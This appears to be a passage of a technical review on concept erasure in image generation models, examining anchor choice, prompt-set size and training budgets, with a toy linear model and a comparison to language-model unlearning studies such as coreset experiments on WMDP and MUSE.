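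In the five-object test where AP had a PSR-5 of 79.9%, AGE reached 95.6% with almost the same erasure. This result depends on the vocabulary searched for anchors. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names, ESR-5 was 93.5% and PSR-5 was 94.4%. When ChatGPT supplied 100 objects that resembled each target, preservation rose to 96.5%, but erasure fell to 41.8%. For "church", the search had found anchors such as "chapel" and "shrine". In a separate check on the unedited model, a classifier's top five guesses included "church" for every picture of a chapel, so a model edited with such an anchor still draws churches.

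Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *EraseFlow*. Their method generates an image from the anchor prompt, records every denoising step, and trains the model to follow the same steps when it gets the target prompt. They tried several anchors for nudity and measured the share of 142 risky prompts that still produced nudity. The share was 93.7% for the unedited model.

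| Kind of anchor | Anchor prompt | Prompts still producing nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the target | "A model wearing lingerie" | 44.3% |
| Close to the target | "A shirtless man" | 40.1% |
| Unrelated | "A bowl of fruit" | 51.4% |
| Unrelated | "A mountain view" | 44.4% |
| Unrelated | "A red car" | 38.0% |
| Opposite | "A person in a long-sleeve business suit" | 29.6% |
| Opposite | "A person in winter cloth and scarf" | 23.2% |
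| Opposite | "A person in complete clothing" | 7.0% |
| Opposite | "Fully Dressed" | 2.8% |
| Empty | (no words) | 9.8% |

Kusumba and colleagues conclude that erasure improves as the anchor moves from close to neutral to opposite. The table only partly supports this, because the unrelated anchors did no better than the close ones. Scores also differ by a factor of ten among the opposite anchors, even though a person in a business suit, one of the weaker ones, is fully dressed. The two best anchors describe clothing in general, while the other two name particular garments, which may explain the difference. Kusumba and colleagues also found that the anchor affects how quickly training converges. Their runs lasted only 20 iterations, so some of the poor scores may come from unfinished training.

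Much of the disagreement with AGE comes from what "close" means. A Clumber spaniel looks much like an English springer but is a different breed, so a picture of a Clumber contains no trace of the target, but a picture of a model in lingerie still shows much of what a nudity detector detects. AGE's search for a nudity anchor found "model", "drawing" and "toy", which are related to the target but only weakly linked to the most sensitive body parts.

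The two studies also measured different things. Bui and colleagues found that anchors differed mainly in how much they damaged closely related concepts, an effect Kusumba and colleagues did not test. For objects and logos, Kusumba and colleagues themselves used anchors close to the target: "Sports shoes" for Nike shoes, "Glass bottle" for a Coca-Cola bottle and "White horse" for the wings of Pegasus. Unrelated anchors worked about as well as an empty prompt in the AGE study but much worse in *EraseFlow*, and this difference remains unexplained.

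Broader categories worked better as anchors in *Differential Vector Erasure* than in the AGE study. Zhang and colleagues used them to erase 12 objects. The erased object still appeared in 3.3% of images, and accuracy on other objects was 86.3%, compared with 88.3% for unedited Flux. Anchors chosen by a language model gave comparable results. But the method corrects an image only when generation is moving towards the target, and the test covered unrelated objects, whereas broad anchors in the AGE study harmed closely related concepts.

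Overall, the evidence favours an anchor that shares as much as possible with the target but whose pictures do not show it. For a logo, that means the same product without the brand. It is unclear whether the same anchor is also best inside matched pairs, because none of the anchor comparisons varied the context and Pham and colleagues did not compare anchors. When they added pairs to AGE, erasure of the five objects increased but preservation decreased.

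Pairs also carry a risk that a bare anchor avoids, because the rest of the prompt can bring the target back. One of Pham and colleagues' test prompts has Mario jumping a pipe with Princess Peach. If a training pair replaced "Mario" with "a plumber" there, the original model might well draw Mario anyway, and the run would then train the edited model to keep him. No experiment has measured how often this happens, but it is easy to check for by generating images from every anchor prompt with the unedited model, running the recogniser from step 2 on them, and dropping any pair whose anchor side shows the target.

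Descriptions that omit the concept's name are harder to pair, because there is no name to swap. The anchor prompt for "a four-wheeled vehicle for commuting" has to be a new description, such as "a two-wheeled vehicle for commuting", which keeps the purpose but changes the feature that makes it a car.

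## How many prompts to use

The advice to use 5 to 10 prompts comes from a single experiment. Pham and colleagues erased Henry Cavill with sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 prompts, and all four sets worked about equally well. In experiments with other targets and methods, sets of 10 or fewer did worse than larger ones in at least one respect.

Two of those experiments use methods not yet described in this report. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes TICoE (text-image collaborative erasing), which trains on pictures of the target and on blends of the prompts in its set. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) removes concepts from Flux by switching off some of its neurons.

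| Method and target | Prompts | Target still present | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, "Henry Cavill" | Name only | 8.20% | 82.37% |
| | 5 | 0.35% | 86.92% |
| | 10 | 0.18% | 90.10% |
| | 20 | 0.05% | 87.00% |
| | 50 | 0.05% | 87.75% |
| UCE, "Henry Cavill" | Name only | 10.25% | 88.97% |
| | 5 | 8.90% | 90.60% |
| | 10 | 7.33% | 90.52% |
| | 20 | 6.95% | 89.05% |
| | 50 | 7.50% | 90.00% |
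| TICoE, "gun" | No prompt blending | 38% | FID 30.4 |
| | 10 | 26% | FID 31.2 |
| | 20 | 12% | FID 29.5 |
| | 40 | 20% | FID 30.9 |
| | 50 | 22% | FID 31.0 |
| Neuron mask on Flux, "nudity" | 1 | 41% | FID 89.3 |
| | 8 | 29% | FID 45.5 |
| | 16 | 16% | FID 49.2 |
| | 20 | 4% | FID 41.3 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method, "Grumpy Cat" | 10, 50, 200 | Fell more slowly with 10 or 50 than with 200 | Curves only |

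The percentages for Cavill are GPT-scores, and those in the preservation column were measured on other celebrities. For "gun", the third column is the share of test prompts that still produced a gun after an attack optimised their wording. For "nudity", it is the share of images in which a detector found nudity (64% for unedited Flux). Because the measures differ, only rows for the same method and target are comparable.

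### One actor, 5 to 50 prompts

In the Cavill test, every prompt paired his name with one simple action, such as "A photo of Henry Cavill gesturing". Pham and colleagues call this Level 1 complexity, with the bare name as Level 0. To test erasure, the researchers generated 1,000 images from prompts that ranged from the bare name to busy scenes and close-up portraits. To test preservation, they generated 1,500 images of 15 other celebrities.

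The erasure scores for ESD are so low that they are easier to compare as rating points. Each image can receive up to 4 points, so the maximum for 1,000 images is 4,000. Keyword ESD received 328 points, ESD with 5 prompts received 14, and ESD with 20 or 50 prompts received only 2 each. Five prompts removed nearly all of the likeness, so the larger sets could improve erasure very little.

A harder edit would better test whether the number of prompts matters. For example, after ESD erased five objects at once with 20 pairs each, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in about 18% of images. Pham and colleagues varied the number only for Cavill, so it is unclear whether more prompts would have helped with the five objects or fewer would have done just as well.

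In the caption to their figures, they recommend sets of 5 to 10 prompts as the best trade-off between erasure and preservation, but in the text they describe performance as stable regardless of the number. The figures fit the description in the text better. ESD's preservation score was highest with 10 prompts, second highest with 50 and lowest with 5, so there is no sign that preservation worsens as the set grows. UCE preserved other celebrities slightly better with 5 or 10 prompts, but its erasure was best with 20 and worst with 5.

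### Differences too small to trust

Pham and colleagues report the scores of keyword ESD on Cavill twice, in their main comparison of methods and in the test of set sizes. Three of the preservation scores are identical in both places (80.90 for CLIP-i, 29.39 for CLIP-t and 0.58 for LPIPS), so both sets of scores very likely come from the same images. Yet the preservation GPT-score differs by 2.34 points, at 80.03% in one place and 82.37% in the other.

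Using 10 prompts scored 2.35 points higher than using 50, and just over 3 points higher than using 5 or 20. Rating the same images again could therefore change the scores by about as much as changing the number of prompts did.

One such mismatch could be a copying error, but there is a second. In the main comparison, the scores for Diversified-UCE (UCE with added contexts) match the 20-prompt row of the size test on five of the six measures. The preservation GPT-score differs, at 90.95% instead of 89.05%.

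This match suggests that Diversified-UCE used 20 prompts for Cavill, although Pham and colleagues state that it used five per concept in their main experiments. Erasure was weaker with five prompts, which lowered the GPT-score from 10.25% to only 8.90%, compared with 6.95% for 20 prompts. Anyone who uses five prompts may therefore get less than half of the reported improvement.

The CLIP scores do not show how many prompts to use either. For erasure, keyword ESD has a CLIP-i of 60.93 in one place and 57.21 in the other, though both should be the same edit under the same test. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the 2.1-point difference across the four set sizes.

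Rating noise is only part of the uncertainty. Random variation in the generated images would give each GPT-score a standard error of up to 0.9 points if the 1,500 preservation images were independent. Training adds more variation, since a second run with the same prompts would end with slightly different weights. The choice of prompts also adds variation, probably more for small sets, because one poor prompt makes up 20% of a set of 5 but only 2% of a set of 50. Training on several different sets of 5 would show how much results vary at that size, but the published figures give one result per size, without error bars.

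The evidence that prompt sets work better than the name alone is much stronger, at least for ESD. Every set size cut the erasure score from 8.20% to 0.35% or less and improved preservation by 4.6 to 7.7 points. For one well-known actor, five short prompts worked far better than the name, and using 50 brought no visible further benefit. The experiment does not show that 5 to 10 prompts are better than 20, or that five would be enough for an object, a style or nudity.

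### Targets that needed more than ten

The clearest evidence for a larger set comes from erasing nudity from Flux. Zhang, Jin and colleagues train a mask over the model's neurons so that the final image for a target prompt moves towards the one the original model generates for an empty prompt. A second term in the loss keeps images for neutral captions close to the original model's. Their target prompts are long scene descriptions with a slot for the concept, unlike the short actions in the Cavill test.

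Detection fell from 41% with one prompt to 4% with 20. The last four prompts accounted for 12 points of that drop, so the rate had not levelled off. The researchers considered 4% acceptable and stopped at 20 prompts for efficiency. A larger prompt set might have helped with the adversarial prompts in a collection called Ring-A-Bell, 12% to 19% of which still produced nudity.

The quality of the prompts mattered as much as their number. Zhang, Jin and colleagues kept only prompts whose unsafe and neutral pictures had similar backgrounds, so that the pictures differed mainly in nudity. Without this filter, detection was 28% instead of 4%. Their default settings imply that the unfiltered set also had 20 prompts. If so, it did no better than 8 filtered prompts.

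The evidence from TICoE is weaker, and it mixes two separate measurements. TICoE calls its prompt set a *prompt bank*. GPT-5.0 expands the target's name into related phrases, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church", and the text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding. At every training step the method draws random weights and blends the embeddings:

$$e=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i e_i,\qquad w\sim\text{Dirichlet}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau},\dots,\tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)$$

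Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $e_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to draw such weights at random, and the temperature τ, 0.7 by default, controls how uneven they are. The blend $e$ replaces the target prompt in a loss like ESD's.

For the first measurement, Li and colleagues varied the size of the bank from 5 to 50 prompts and computed how similar the blends were to the embedding of the target's name. Similarity rose with bank size and levelled off above 30 prompts. They take this as a sign that about 30 prompts give a complete representation of the concept.

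That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measurement involves no edited model and similarity to the name doesn't measure coverage of other wordings. Judging by the formula, a larger bank probably makes the blends less varied. Before any noise or rescaling, their spread around the bank's average is $1/\sqrt{1+N/\tau}$ times the spread of the prompts. At the default temperature, that is 26% with 10 prompts and 12% with 50. As the bank grows, the blends move closer to its average, and this alone tends to raise their average similarity to the name.

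The second measurement, shown in the table, does test edited models. The attack succeeded on 26% of the prompts with a bank of 10, 12% with 20, 20% with 40 and 22% with 50. Li and colleagues describe the larger banks as bringing "only marginal gains", but the attack succeeded more often with them than with the bank of 20.

Even the difference between 10 and 20 may be due to chance. All the erasure scores in this comparison of bank sizes are multiples of 2%, which suggests the test used 50 prompts. If so, the attack succeeded 13 times with the bank of 10 and 6 times with the bank of 20. The other two erasure measures differ little between sizes. Ordinary prompts produced a gun at most 2% of the time with any bank from 10 to 50, and a different attack succeeded at most 4% of the time.

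The complete version of TICoE has an attack success rate of 2%, but Li and colleagues don't list its bank size. If it uses about 30 prompts, where the similarity curve levels off, size alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the rate would have to fall from 12% at 20 prompts to 2% at 30 and then rise to 20% at 40.

In 2023, Kumari and colleagues measured how the number of prompts affected training speed. They normally used 200 prompts for an object or character, with "cat" changed to "Grumpy Cat" in each, so their prompts were already matched pairs. When they reduced the number to 50 or 10 but kept 1,000 training images, training took longer to converge. This supports using varied prompts when training time is short, but it does not show that a small set would end up worse after enough steps.

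The same researchers used far fewer prompts for a much narrower target: single training images that the model had memorised. They trained on four target prompts (the original caption and three paraphrases that often reproduced the image) and steered them towards ten other paraphrases that rarely did. Averaged over eight images, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. They tested only the original captions, so other paraphrases may still have produced near-copies.

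At the other extreme, the closed-form edit for sexual content in *TRCE* worked far better with 300 prompts than with 15 or 20, but using 750 brought no further improvement on standard prompts.

These results fit the idea that broader targets need more prompts. A memorised image has one caption and its paraphrases, an actor has a name, and sexual content has dozens of words and many more phrases. But studies of different targets almost always use different methods, which could also explain the pattern. A direct test would use a single method and vary the number of prompts for several targets.

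### A fixed training budget

Most of these experiments have a further weakness, because with a fixed number of steps a larger set also repeats each prompt less often. If a run has $S$ steps, uses $B$ target prompts per step and draws them evenly from a set of $N$, each prompt gets

$$r=\frac{S\,B}{N}$$

uses. In these experiments, that number varies widely.

| Experiment | Total uses | Uses per prompt |
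|---|---|---|
| ESD on Cavill, assuming 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 200 with 5 prompts, 20 with 50 |
| Neuron mask on Flux | 1,600 | 1,600 with 1 prompt, 200 with 8, 80 with 20 |
| "Grumpy Cat", first 100 steps | 800 | 80 with 10 prompts, 16 with 50, 4 with 200 |

Pham and colleagues do not give the number of steps, so the first row assumes ESD's usual setting. The Flux row assumes that all four prompts in each training batch contain the target.

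The flat results for Cavill could therefore hide two effects that cancel out. Compared with a set of 5 prompts, a set of 50 might cover more wordings but give the model too little training on each. With longer training, the larger set might perform better.

On Flux, the budget may instead make small sets look worse than they are. The single-prompt run damaged the model badly, raising FID from 40.4 to 89.3. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute the poor results of small sets to overfitting, which is plausible after up to 1,600 uses of the same prompt. A shorter run might have done less damage but also erased less.

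Keeping the number of uses per prompt constant doesn't solve the problem, because a set of 50 prompts would then train for ten times as many steps as a set of 5, and longer training can strengthen both the erasure and the damage to other concepts. It is fairer to save the model at several points during each run and compare preservation where erasure is equal.

The curves for "Grumpy Cat" come closest to this design. In that experiment, repetition did not make up for a lack of variety. After the same number of steps, the set of 10 prompts was still behind the set of 200, even though each of its prompts had been used 20 times as often.

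### Running time

Computing time is a poor reason to prefer a small prompt set. Pham and colleagues timed one method from each family with and without their added contexts.

| Method | Keyword version | With added contexts |
|---|---|---|
| AGE | 5 h 5 min 16 s | 5 h 19 min 4 s |
| UCE | 3 s | 23 s |

AGE took about 14 minutes longer, an increase of 4.5%. UCE took nearly eight times as long, but that amounts to only 20 seconds.

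These timings do not match the paper's theoretical analysis, although Pham and colleagues describe the two as closely aligned. In the analysis, each step of an output-based method requires computation proportional to the number of prompts, so using 20 prompts would increase AGE's time from five hours to about a hundred. The measured increase is so small that the program most likely draws one prompt per step and keeps the number of steps fixed. If so, training on 50 prompts would take about as long as training on 5, and the trade-off between variety and repetition applies to these experiments too.

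Checking the prompts takes longer as the set grows, because both sides of every pair need test pictures. The supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts* reports generating about one picture per second on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000. At that speed, ten pictures for each side of a pair take under two minutes for 5 pairs and about 17 minutes for 50. A recognition model can sort pictures of a famous face, but for an artist's style a person may have to look at all 1,000 pictures from the 50 pairs.

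### The same prompts in seven methods

How a method uses its prompts can matter much more than how many there are. In their supplement, Li and colleagues gave seven methods the same prompt bank for "gun" and measured how often the edited models could still draw a related object. That rate ranged from 30% to 92% across the methods.

They do not name the related object for this test, but it is almost certainly "camera". TICoE and FMN (Forget-Me-Not, which edits the model's attention to the target) have exactly the same scores here as for "camera" in the main paper, and every score in the comparison fits a count out of 63 images. If so, the two sets of results show how each method's scores changed when it switched from its usual prompts to the shared bank.

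| Method | Successful attacks: usual prompts | Successful attacks: shared bank | Cameras preserved: usual prompts | Cameras preserved: shared bank | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 20% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 44 |
| UCE | 36% | 20% | 87.3% | 39.7% | 2 |
| FMN | 64% | 62% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 3 |
| SPM | 60% | 44% | 86.4% | 63.5% | 75 |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 8% | 39.7% | 30.2% | 121 |
| TRCE | Not tested | 32% | Not tested | 87.3% | 113 |
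| TICoE | 2% | 2% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 52 |

Co-Erasing and TICoE both train on pictures of the target as well as text. The times are for the runs with the shared bank. TICoE's scores are the same in both columns because the shared bank is TICoE's own.

Among the five other methods with both sets of results, the bank made attacks less successful for four, but it also reduced camera preservation for four of the five. UCE changed the most, with successful attacks falling from 36% to 20% and camera preservation falling by 48 points. One-sided augmentation has a similar effect and may well be the cause, since the bank contains phrases for the target only and the supplement mentions no matching anchors.

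Some of the high preservation scores come from weak edits. FMN preserved cameras, but the attack still succeeded on 62% of prompts. TRCE and TICoE combined good preservation with much stronger erasure, so a large bank does not have to damage related objects. Their preservation results differ by only three images out of 63, too few to rank them. Li and colleagues built the bank for their own method, and the other methods might have done better with settings tuned to the bank.

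ESD's preservation score for Cavill varied by about 3 points between sets of 5 and 50 prompts, while the seven methods differed by 62 points on identical prompts. The two measures are not directly comparable, but if a model can no longer generate cameras after unlearning, a different anchor or stronger preservation would probably help more than a smaller prompt set.

### Choosing a number

With an output-based method, 20 matched pairs are a sensible starting point. Sets of 20 gave the lowest or joint-lowest rate of the target in the Cavill, gun and Flux tests, and training on them took little more compute than training on sets of 5. Ten may be enough for a single famous person, especially if someone has to check every prompt by eye. For a broad target such as nudity, 20 should be the minimum. The *TRCE* results suggest that a closed-form edit for such a target may need hundreds.

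A small trial can show whether a particular target needs more:

1. Write and check 40 pairs, and set aside a separate group of test prompts.
2. Draw two different sets of 10 from the 40, and two different sets of 20.
3. Train on all four sets with the same number of steps, saving the model at several points along the way.
4. Compare erasure and preservation on the test prompts. If the two sets of 10 differ from each other as much as they differ from the sets of 20, the trial gives no reason to prefer the larger size.
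5. If the sets of 20 are clearly better, train on all 40, once with the same number of steps and once with twice as many.

Li and colleagues report 44 minutes per run for ESD, so the first four runs take about three hours. Using two sets of each size gives a rough measure, missing from the published experiments, of how much the results vary when the number of prompts stays the same.

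## Why a few prompts can be enough

Every fine-tuning prompt for Henry Cavill contains his name, while each action, such as waving, appears in only one or two of them. If fine-tuning fits all the prompts with a small change to the weights, most of that change will therefore be tied to his name. A toy linear model, with one weight matrix in place of the whole network, illustrates how quickly this effect grows with the number of prompts. Its numbers come from algebra, not from an experiment.

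### A toy model of matched pairs

Let the embedding of target prompt $i$ be $t+u_i$, where $t$ represents the target and is the same in every prompt, and $u_i$ represents the context and differs from prompt to prompt. Their squared lengths are $T$ and $U$, so $U/T$ measures how large the context part is relative to the target part. All the parts are orthogonal to each other. The matching anchor prompt has the same context, so its embedding is $a+u_i$.

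As in the closed-form methods, the edited matrix $W'$ must send each target prompt where the original matrix $W$ sends its anchor prompt, so $W'(t+u_i)=W(a+u_i)$. Let $D=W'-W$ be the change in the weights. Subtracting $W(t+u_i)$ from both sides cancels the context:

$$D(t+u_i)=W(a-t)=d\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n$$

Every prompt therefore needs the same change in output, $d$. Many matrices produce this change, and the toy example uses the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. Gradient descent on a linear model ends at exactly this matrix if it starts from the original weights and runs until the loss is zero.

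The smallest matrix has the form $D=d\,v^{\top}$, where $v$ is the shortest vector whose dot product with every training embedding is 1. That vector is a sum of the training embeddings, all with the same weight $c$:

$$v=c\sum_{j=1}^{n}(t+u_j),\qquad v\cdot(t+u_i)=c\,(nT+U)=1,\qquad c=\frac{1}{nT+U}$$

Two results follow. For a prompt that puts the target in a new context, the edit achieves this share of the intended change:

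$$v\cdot(t+u_{\text{new}})=\frac{nT}{nT+U}$$

For a training context without the target, the right change would be zero, but the edit shifts it by

$$v\cdot u_i=\frac{U}{nT+U}$$

The two shares add up to 1, so a training prompt always gets the full change. The number of prompts determines how much of that change comes through the target and how much through the context. If the only prompt is "Henry Cavill waving" and $T=U$, half of the change comes through the context, "waving".

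| Prompts | New context, $U=T$ | New context, $U=4T$ | Shift of each training context, $U=T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Going from 1 to 5 simple prompts achieves another 33 percentage points of the intended change, and going from 5 to 50 adds only 15. Busier prompts need a larger set. Reaching a share $s$ of the intended change takes $\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{U}{T}$ prompts, so 90% takes 9 prompts when $U=T$ and 36 when $U=4T$.

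The toy model also suggests why a set of 50 prompts may not need ten times as many training steps as a set of 5. At the start of training, an update on any prompt moves the target part by the same amount, regardless of context. For the same number of steps, the target is therefore trained about equally with either set, even though each context in the larger set gets fewer updates.

### The same model with one-sided prompts

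One-sided augmentation maps every target prompt to the plain anchor, so $W'(t+u_i)=Wa$ for all $i$. Rearranging gives $W'u_i=Wa-W't$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$, so the edited matrix gives the same output, $q$, for every training context, including "waving" and "standing in a park".

The smallest change to the weights makes $q$ a compromise. It minimises the cost of moving the target's output plus the cost of moving each context's output:

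$$\frac{\|d-q\|_2^2}{T}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|q-Wu_i\|_2^2}{U}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad q=\frac{U\,d+T\sum_i Wu_i}{nT+U}$$

When $T=U=1$, a set of $n$ prompts makes each context lose $n/(n+1)$ of its own output, which is 0.83 with 5 prompts, 0.95 with 20 and 0.98 with 50. A larger one-sided set therefore damages more contexts, and each of them more severely. A larger set of matched pairs also changes more contexts, but it changes each of them less.

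### What the toy leaves out

Real contexts overlap. Suppose all the Cavill prompts describe indoor scenes, so that every context contains a common part $s$ with squared length $S$, plus a part of its own with squared length $R$. The common part appears in every prompt, just as the target does, and the algebra cannot separate them. The target's share of the change becomes

$$v\cdot t=\frac{nT}{n(T+S)+R}$$

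With $T=1$ and $S=R=0.5$, this value is 0.63 for 5 prompts and 0.66 for 50, and it never exceeds 0.67. Up to a third of the change is tied to the indoor setting, however many indoor prompts the set contains, so an outdoor prompt would get only about two-thirds of the intended change. Adding a few outdoor prompts would help more than adding dozens of indoor ones.

A concept can also have several senses, each with its own $t$. Prompts for one sense have no effect on another if their $t$s are at right angles. If 20 prompts are spread evenly over ten such senses, each sense gets two, and the share on a new context falls from 0.95 to 0.67. This may be why nudity needed more prompts than Cavill did, and why prompts that named Mario did not help with a description of him.

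The largest omission is nonlinearity. The text encoder mixes the words of a prompt instead of adding them up, and the U-Net applies its weights over many denoising steps. A recogniser's output is also not proportional to the change in the weights. In the noise test on embeddings, for example, detection of a church collapsed between noise ratios of 0.3 and 0.8. If a face disappears in a similarly sudden way, a set that achieves 83% of the intended change could look almost as good as one that achieves 98%.

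### How the predictions compare with the measurements

The toy model reproduces the flat results for Cavill between 5 and 50 prompts, but many other models would too. Predicting where each kind of training works would be a stricter test. For that, the toy model needs to give the target's bare name its own context, perhaps the plain portrait that the image model generates by default. A keyword baseline is then a set of one prompt. Without this context, the toy model would make the bare name the ideal training prompt, with perfect transfer to every scene.

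Pham and colleagues' five-object test of ESD, scored by ESR-5, allows the comparison. The other prompts included close-ups, mid-range views, distant views, and new scenes of the kind used in training.

| Training | Toy: bare name | Toy: other prompts | Measured: bare name | Measured: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 93% | 64% to 77% |
| 20 matched pairs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 69% | 81% to 89% |

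The toy model correctly predicts that training on the name works best on the name and that training on pairs works better everywhere else. Training on pairs also worked about as well on distant views (89%) as on new scenes of the trained kind (86%), as the toy model predicts for equally unfamiliar contexts. But it doesn't explain why the bare name did so much worse than the other prompts after training on pairs. One guess is that an object on its own fills the picture and so gives the edited model a much stronger cue than an object in a scene.

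Explanations for the wider pattern have very different support.

| Explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the context between target and anchor protects other content | Pairs preserved more than one-sided prompts with ESD, AP and AdvUnlearn | Tested |
| Varied prompts carry the edit over to new contexts | Better erasure in all four kinds of scene with ESD and AP | Tested for objects |
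| A few prompts are enough because they share the target | Fits the results for Cavill | Conjecture |
| Busier prompts need a larger set | Pham and colleagues compared simpler and busier prompts only in sets of 20 | Conjecture |
| One-sided damage grows with the size of the set | The one-sided comparison did not vary the size | Conjecture |

When Pham and colleagues trained ESD on 20 very busy prompts for Cavill, erasure was weaker than with 20 simpler ones. They attribute this to what they call signal dilution, in which the scene increasingly overwhelms the face as denoising proceeds. In the toy model, adding more prompts can solve the problem of busy prompts, but if the face barely influences the picture, more prompts of the same kind may not help.

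A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these accounts. One could train a model on 5, 20 and 50 pairs at two levels of complexity, then generate images of the training contexts without the target, for example "a woman waving". If the toy model is right, those images should change less as the set grows, and the more complex sets should need more prompts to reach the same erasure on new contexts.

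### A separate test in language models

Studies of language models provide evidence on the same question, though from very different material. Unlearning methods for these models train on a *forget set*, a collection of texts about the subject to remove, and usually on a retain set of unrelated text. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the forget set unlearning requires. They call a subset that works as well as the whole set a *coreset*.

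They used two common methods. Representation Misdirection Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal response to each word of the forget texts towards one fixed random direction. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) makes the forget texts less probable than they were under the original model.

One of the benchmarks Pal and colleagues used, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity with four-option questions, so guessing gets 25% right. It has about 25,000 source articles, but the standard procedure trains on only 600 for each subject. They drew random subsets of those 600. The table gives the percentage of questions the model still answered correctly.

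| Method and subject | Unedited | All 600 articles | 60 articles | 30 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 64.7 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| NPO, biology | 64.7 | 25.9 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 32.8 |

Thirty articles, 5% of the set, worked about as well as all 600. General knowledge, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, stayed within 2 points of the full-set result. RMU remained effective with 1%, or six articles, while NPO needed about 5%. The figures for the subsets are averages over five random draws, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 4.2 points, so the small differences between columns mean little.

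Three methods of selecting the articles worked only marginally better than choosing them at random. They ranked articles by their effect on the training gradient, their position within a cluster of similar texts, or how well the model seemed to have memorised them.

The smaller sets saved data but not computation. RMU used the 600 articles once, the 60 articles ten times, the 30 articles 20 times and the six articles 100 times, which makes 600 uses in every case. Image runs with a fixed number of steps involve the same trade-off. With a single pass, the small subsets did not match the full set. Repetition could therefore replace variety on WMDP, but with Grumpy Cat the small prompt set still did worse despite more repetition.

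The results are less uniform on their other benchmark, MUSE, where the models have to forget the Harry Potter books or a collection of BBC news articles.

- **Books, RMU.** The score for reproducing the text fell from 99.6 to 5.4 with the full set and to 4.0 with a random 5%. The smaller set also preserved more of the knowledge that should remain, with a score of 54.6 compared with 40.3 (67.0 before the edit).
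- **News, NPO.** The full set reduced verbatim reproduction from 58.3 to 0. A random 10% reduced it only to 20.5, which is still about the level of a model that never trained on those articles.
- **News, NPO, privacy.** MUSE also scores how easily an outsider can tell that the articles were in the training data, with 0 as the ideal. The score was −98.7 before the edit and −99.6 after training on 10%, so that edit did nothing for privacy. The full set overshot to 107.4.

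Pal and colleagues describe unlearning with coresets as lossless. That fits WMDP much better than the news articles.

Preservation was better with fewer book excerpts, which resembles the toy model's prediction for one-sided prompts. Like the toy model, RMU maps every text to the same target, so a larger set could do more damage. The parallel is loose, because RMU has a retain term and the toy model does not, and because the smaller sets did not improve preservation on MMLU.

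### Keywords as an explanation

Pal and colleagues attribute the coreset effect to a small number of influential words. They asked the language model o1 to mark every word related to chemistry, biology or disease in the biology articles. Then they deleted the other words and ran RMU on what was left. This produced most of the unlearning achieved with the complete articles and didn't reduce MMLU accuracy much.

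A random 5% of the articles contained about 14% of all the keywords, because common keywords recur across articles. Pal and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes small subsets effective. But the model lost the hazardous knowledge even though the subset lacked the other 86% of the keywords, so the edit must have spread from the words in the subset to related words outside it. In the toy's terms, the articles have a large part in common and relatively small parts of their own.

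The keyword experiment supports this account but does not settle it. The keyword runs lasted 300 passes, while the runs on complete articles in a 5% subset lasted 20, and no control run used the deleted words or an equal number of random ones. Pal and colleagues also suspect that the benchmark texts are unusually repetitive, and they expect the effect would be smaller if the texts were independent of one another.

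*Learning What to Forget* (2026) builds on the idea that some words matter more than others. It proposes ATWU, which learns how much weight to give each token. Its tests use TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. For a small Llama model, NPO reduced the score for reproducing the original answers from 0.73 to 0.10, but the score on paraphrased questions fell only from 90.5 to 47.5. ATWU reduced the two scores to 0.04 and 37.5. Weighting the tokens helped, but much of the information still came back when the questions were reworded.

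### Is a model trained on less material equally robust?

Pal and colleagues checked in several ways whether a small forget set could produce the right test scores but still leave the model easier to restore.

Researchers averaged the weights of a model trained on a subset with those of a model trained on the full set, in varying proportions. Hazardous knowledge stayed at about the same low level across these proportions, most clearly for the 5% and 10% subsets. This suggests that the two training runs ended in the same region of possible weights.

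Training on the smaller sets did not make the biology models more vulnerable to an attack with optimised prompt prefixes. The attack raised accuracy on hazardous questions by 21.8 points after training on the full set, 19.0 after training on 10% of it and 20.7 after training on 5%.

Pal and colleagues did find a weakness when they fine-tuned NPO models on unrelated material, using up to 600 school mathematics problems or news items. Hazardous knowledge returned in all the models, and in some cases it returned faster and to a greater extent in those trained on subsets. They think that later training can override an edit based on fewer examples. The equivalent check for image models would be to edit one model with 5 prompts and another with 50, then fine-tune both on harmless pictures. The Cavill experiment measured the model only after the edit, without further training.

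### Variety and paraphrase in later work

A random subset of a varied collection is still fairly varied, so the coreset results do not show that variety is unimportant. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the variety of the text directly. They had GPT-4o-mini write a textbook about the subject to forget. The model first listed ten subfields, then wrote bullet points for four levels of reader, from elementary school to PhD, and expanded these into chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set. Leaving out stages made the text more repetitive.

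The table shows their overall score, where higher is better. The score gives equal weight to the loss of the target knowledge and the change in general abilities.

| Subject | All stages | Some stages left out | All three stages left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 17.8 | 12.7 to 13.5 | 14.2 |
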